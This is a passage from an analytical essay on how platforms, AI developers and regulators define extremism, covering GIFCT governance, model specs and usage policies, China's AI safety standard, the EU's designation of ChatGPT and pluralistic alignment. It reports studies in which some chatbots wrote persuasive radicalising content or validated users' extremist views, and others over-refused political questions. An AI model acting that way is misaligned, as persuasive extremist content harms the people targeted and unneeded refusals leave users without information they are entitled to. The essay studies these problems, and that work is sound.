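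In their assessment, Allison-Hope and colleagues considered a GIFCT board made up only of the four founding companies unsustainable in the longer term. They suggested that GIFCT consider giving half the votes to civil society groups and experts, with no seats for governments. Some of the people they consulted disagreed, fearing that campaigners who joined the board would lose their independence.

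Five years later, companies still hold every vote on the GIFCT board. GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as permanent members, with Discord and Twitch elected for 2026. Outsiders sit on an advisory committee. Under the committee's terms of reference (GIFCT, 2026), at least 60 percent of members must come from outside government, the chair attends board meetings without a vote, and the board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations.

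Governments can join the committee only if they belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to protect rights online. This keeps out some of the governments most likely to misuse the category. But the current government members are Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand, so no government from Africa, Asia or Latin America takes part. Allison-Hope and colleagues criticised the narrow range of governments in 2021, when the committee still included Ghana's.

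The fifteen rights groups, among them Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Syrian Archive, refused to apply for seats on the committee when GIFCT set it up. They said civil society's participation would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed course, and objected to sitting beside governments that might fund them or put them under surveillance. GIFCT has since met one of their main demands by commissioning and publishing the assessment. They also wanted independent reviewers to examine the content behind the hashes, which would do more than the assessment to help people whose posts the database wrongly matches.

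In *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (May 2026), GIFCT added a framework for assessing and tracking its effects on human rights and said it was preparing a review of its progress since 2021. The advisory committee can comment on that work, but its mandate, which covers priorities, membership criteria and transparency, does not include hearing individual cases. A Syrian whose footage matches a hash still has to appeal to the platform that removed it.

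## Language models and contested definitions of extremism

A Syrian whose footage matches a hash can see that the platform removed it, but people who ask a chatbot about a disputed group often have nothing comparable to notice or appeal against. Suppose a student asks whether the nurse's governing party, which a neighbouring country still bans, is extremist. If the chatbot just answers yes, the student may not realise that a different definition would have led to a different answer.

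A filter makes one decision about a post that somebody else wrote, whereas a language model also has to choose its own words. It might refuse to translate the party's old manifesto. It might summarise the civil war and call the same fighters "rebels" or "terrorists". Even if every sentence in the summary is true, it can favour one side, for example by mentioning the railway bombing and leaving out the clinics.

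### Where a definition enters a model

Developers influence these choices at several stages, often without writing down a definition of extremism.

| Stage | What the developer decides | Possible effect on the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which documents to keep | The model knows the party mainly from its enemies' newspapers |
| Human ratings | Whose preferences to train on | Descriptions that most raters dislike become rare |
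| Written principles | How the model should treat extremism | The model explains the party's appeal but won't write a recruitment speech |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | The company suspends an account |
| Input and output filters | Which text to block | The student sees nothing, although the model wrote an answer |

To use human ratings, developers usually ask people to compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that the method fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also warns that combined ratings may encode a single consensus. If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that calls the party terrorist, the model may learn to give that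 answer almost every time.

Written principles are easier to inspect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, starting with root rules that nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI's system instructions come next, followed by those of businesses that build products on the model, then the user's, and finally guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. A newspaper with an archive tool could tell the model to avoid the word "terrorist", and a student using the tool could not undo that, but neither could authorize the model to help with an attack.

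OpenAI promises that localising its own consumer products will not override any rule ranked above a guideline, except where the law requires it. That exception gives governments a way to affect answers. The company also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially changes that affect fundamental rights.

A developer's principles describe how it intends its models to behave, but models do not always follow them, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour.

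### What three developers prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models, "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI last updated the document on 18 August 2026 and mentioned no change to this rule in its summary in *Model Release Notes*. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism".

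All three connect extremism with violence, so unlike the British government's 2024 definition, they probably do not cover non-violent opponents of democracy.

The companies differ more on borderline cases. Anthropic also bans promoting violence against property, so a leaflet praising activists who smash machines at an arms factory would probably break its policy.

Anthropic's policy does not name a government list, but it prohibits "material support". *Anthropic Usage Policy*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, links the phrase to the American statute on designated foreign groups. Anthropic's wording is broader than the statute because it covers organisations and individuals "associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour, whether or not anyone has designated them. If the nurse asked for help with a fundraising letter for one of the party's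 clinics, she could check a list of designated groups under American law, but under Anthropic's policy the company would decide whether a party that once had an armed wing is still "associated with" terrorism.

National lists of banned groups can also apply through Anthropic's general rule against breaking the law in the user's jurisdiction. While Britain's ban on Palestine Action lasts, a request for a placard supporting the group could violate the policy in London but not in Chicago.

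Another clause bars customers from using the model to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", although the policy allows ordinary content moderation. A platform could therefore use Claude, Anthropic's model, to enforce its own rule on extremism, while a police unit looking for posts to remove would have trouble justifying the same use. The policy is less clear about cases where the police refer a post and the platform asks Claude whether it breaks the platform's rules. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers.

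### What China's standard requires

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets detailed requirements for how companies build and test models. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including "promotion of terrorism or extremism". That entry appears under violations of "socialist core values", alongside inciting separatism and harming the national image, and the standard does not define it. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

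A company may not train on a data source if more than 5 percent of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy". Under the testing guidance, companies should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the group that includes extremism. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

The standard is also meant to prevent excessive refusals. The company prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, ethnic groups and history. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

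These tests largely measure whether a model follows its developer's idea of extremism, because the developer chooses the keywords and questions. The developer might look to other official texts for guidance. But regional rules in Xinjiang, for example, treat face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism, so a developer that took its keywords from them would flag ordinary religious practice.

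The pass marks can also hide failures. The set of questions to refuse must have 500 entries, but only 20 of them have to concern terrorism or extremism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would score 96 percent and pass that test.

The document is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the process by which companies register public AI services. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published an English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. Companies must give users a way to complain, but the standard does not require them to publish their keywords or explain whose definition of extremism led to a refusal.

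### What the EU's designation of ChatGPT covers

The EU has put ChatGPT under closer supervision without prescribing how it should describe any group. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the designation of 31 August 2026 gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with additional duties. The company must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and public security, and those from the spread of illegal content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that independent auditors will examine the search function and that outside researchers will be able to request data.

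These duties can conflict when the subject is extremism. ChatGPT may spread illegal content if it reproduces a banned group's propaganda, but it may restrict the user's access to information if it refuses to discuss a lawful party. OpenAI has to weigh these risks itself, and the designation does not give it a definition of extremism or a list of groups to use.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but it is still unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico's reporting that a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. By the same reasoning, the law would cover ChatGPT's answer to the student if ChatGPT searched the web for the party's legal status, but might not if it answered from its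 training alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

Stan points out that the alternative label, "platform", comes with legal protection for companies that host other people's content. Calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that someone else wrote its answers. A social network can fairly say that the nurse wrote her own post, but a chatbot's developer can't attribute the chatbot's description of her party to an outside author.

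### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect or respect several sets of values instead of one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this, and each would give the student a different kind of response.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or almost everyone accepts it. "The neighbouring country bans the party" is correct in this sense, while "the party is extremist" and "the party was a liberation movement" might both be reasonable.

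This would help the student, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. In a country that jails the party's supporters, few people may tell a pollster they agree with it, so a survey could leave out their view. If almost any answer counts as reasonable, a model might present Islamic State's account of itself as one respectable opinion among several. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest showing how much support each answer has. A range of views is also little use to a moderator, who has to either remove a post or leave it up.

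Producing such answers is becoming easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to cover several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise them. People still have to choose which perspectives the model learns.

A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint it is given. The student could ask for one verdict under the British definition and another under the UN's, and see where they differ. But an education ministry could use the same feature to make a school chatbot treat every opposition party as extremist. Developers therefore have to choose which viewpoints to allow. Steerable models also risk stereotyping people, for instance if a model asked to answer "as a Muslim" gives one opinion for more than a billion people. Even a precise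 instruction does not guarantee a consistent answer, since the models that Nikolaev and Mattheis tested applied the same British definition very differently.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose the party's home country has 10 million adults, 20 percent of whom call it extremist, and the neighbouring country has 30 million, 80 percent of whom do. In the combined population, 26 million of 40 million people call the party extremist, so the model should do so 65 percent of the time. If the developer gives the two countries equal weight, the figure falls to 50 percent, even though nothing about the party has changed.

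This approach makes sense for simulating an opinion poll, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. But the student could get "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday. The approach also repeats a majority's prejudice in proportion to its popularity, which is a serious problem when the majority wants to call a peaceful minority extremist. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment methods make models less representative in this sense, so a developer who wanted this behaviour would probably have to train for it.

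*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that developers should also specify whether success is defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. It suggests this could be combined with Overton pluralism by presenting the range of views within a particular group. That would suit the student's question, because a model could show disagreement within the neighbouring country instead of attributing a single opinion to each country.

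### Juries and public input

Another approach makes the choice of judges explicit. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues developed "jury learning", in which software predicts how individual raters would label a comment. The person using the system specifies the make-up of a jury, and the software selects matching raters from its data and combines their predicted labels. When practitioners chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic, the results differed from the standard system's in 14 percent of cases.

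A platform could use this method to check whether a simulated jury drawn equally from both countries would allow a post about the party. If a jury drawn from only one country reached the opposite verdict, the platform would know that the post was disputed and could send it to a person. However, simulated jurors cannot hear new evidence or persuade one another, and the system can only represent people whose ratings it has, so it could not simulate a Syrian juror from a dataset without Syrian raters.

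Members of the public can also help write a model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The resulting principles had roughly 50% overlap with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

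The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles the public helped to write. The result is less encouraging for disputes about extremism, because the organisers kept statements with support across the main opinion groups and dropped those that divided them. That is a sensible way to find common rules, but it would probably exclude a statement such as "Treat this party as extremist". All the participants were also American, although people in other countries use the models too.

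### How much models differ in practice

In a study published in February 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese language models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. This is strong evidence that Chinese and American models treat Chinese politics differently, but it does not show that American models are generally willing to discuss disputed groups. A fairer comparison would include questions about organisations on the American terrorism lists.

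The language of a question also affects how a model answers. In 2024 Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models in English and Chinese to describe thousands of political figures, then had the models rate how favourable the descriptions were. The English descriptions were more favourable to Hong Kong democracy campaigners such as Jimmy Lai, and the Chinese ones to figures aligned with Beijing. The study covered individuals, not groups, but it suggests that a model could give different accounts of the same movement to two students who ask in different languages.

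Models also vary in how they respond to users who already hold extremist views. In ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, gave high-risk responses in 162 of 180 tests, compared with about one in 30 responses from mainstream systems. ISD concludes that a system's design and objectives probably matter more than the subject and tone of the prompts. The size of the gap supports this, even if other researchers would classify some of the answers differently.

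Checking for violent words is also not enough, because a chatbot can discourage violence and still endorse the conspiracy theory that makes violence seem reasonable. The study's categories can capture this. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* explains that researchers distinguished responses that rebutted a user's claims from those that avoided, validated or escalated them.

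Mainstream developers do not always get this right either. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without any jailbreaking, although Google's policy prohibits facilitating violent extremism.

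### A fixed core and an attributed remainder

One proposal would separate what a model must never do from what it should explain. The model would always refuse to help plan an attack, make a weapon for one or recruit for a violent campaign. For everything else, it would attribute disputed labels to the people who use them. The student would learn that the neighbouring country bans the party because its fighters bombed a station, that the party now governs after winning an election, and that a third country has never banned it.

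OpenAI already uses a similar structure, with a small set of fixed rules and many defaults that users can change. It defends this structure in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) on the grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

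The fixed core works best when a request reveals what the user wants to do. OpenAI's example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should do the arithmetic for someone who only asks for the volume, but refuse a user who says he wants to build the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives. The model can distinguish these requests without classifying the user's cause as extremist or not.

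People will still disagree about where the core ends. A request to plan the destruction of empty military planes is easy to refuse, because destroying them is a crime whatever anyone calls it. A speech defending the people who did it is harder to judge. Persuasion is the most difficult part, since a speech can draw someone towards violence without giving any instructions. Findings from ISD and Kowal and colleagues suggest that a core limited to practical help would be too narrow. It should probably also cover tailored attempts to persuade someone that violence is justified, while leaving room for historians, novelists and people arguing about past wars.

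Attribution also has weaknesses. A model has to choose which authorities to mention and in what order, and it may present an outdated ban as current unless it checks. Listing opinions can also make a well-established fact sound doubtful. The model should state plainly that Islamic State massacred civilians, because disagreement over how to define terrorism does not make the killings uncertain.

Even so, an attributed answer is easier to correct than a bare label. The student can look up the ban, the bombing and the election, and decide whether "extremist" is a fair description. A developer could test this by asking the model about the same groups in several languages and countries and checking whether the basic facts stay the same. Where a government forbids a neutral answer, the developer may have to withhold part of it or leave the market. If it stays and the government allows disclosure,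 it can at least tell users that local law restricted the answer.
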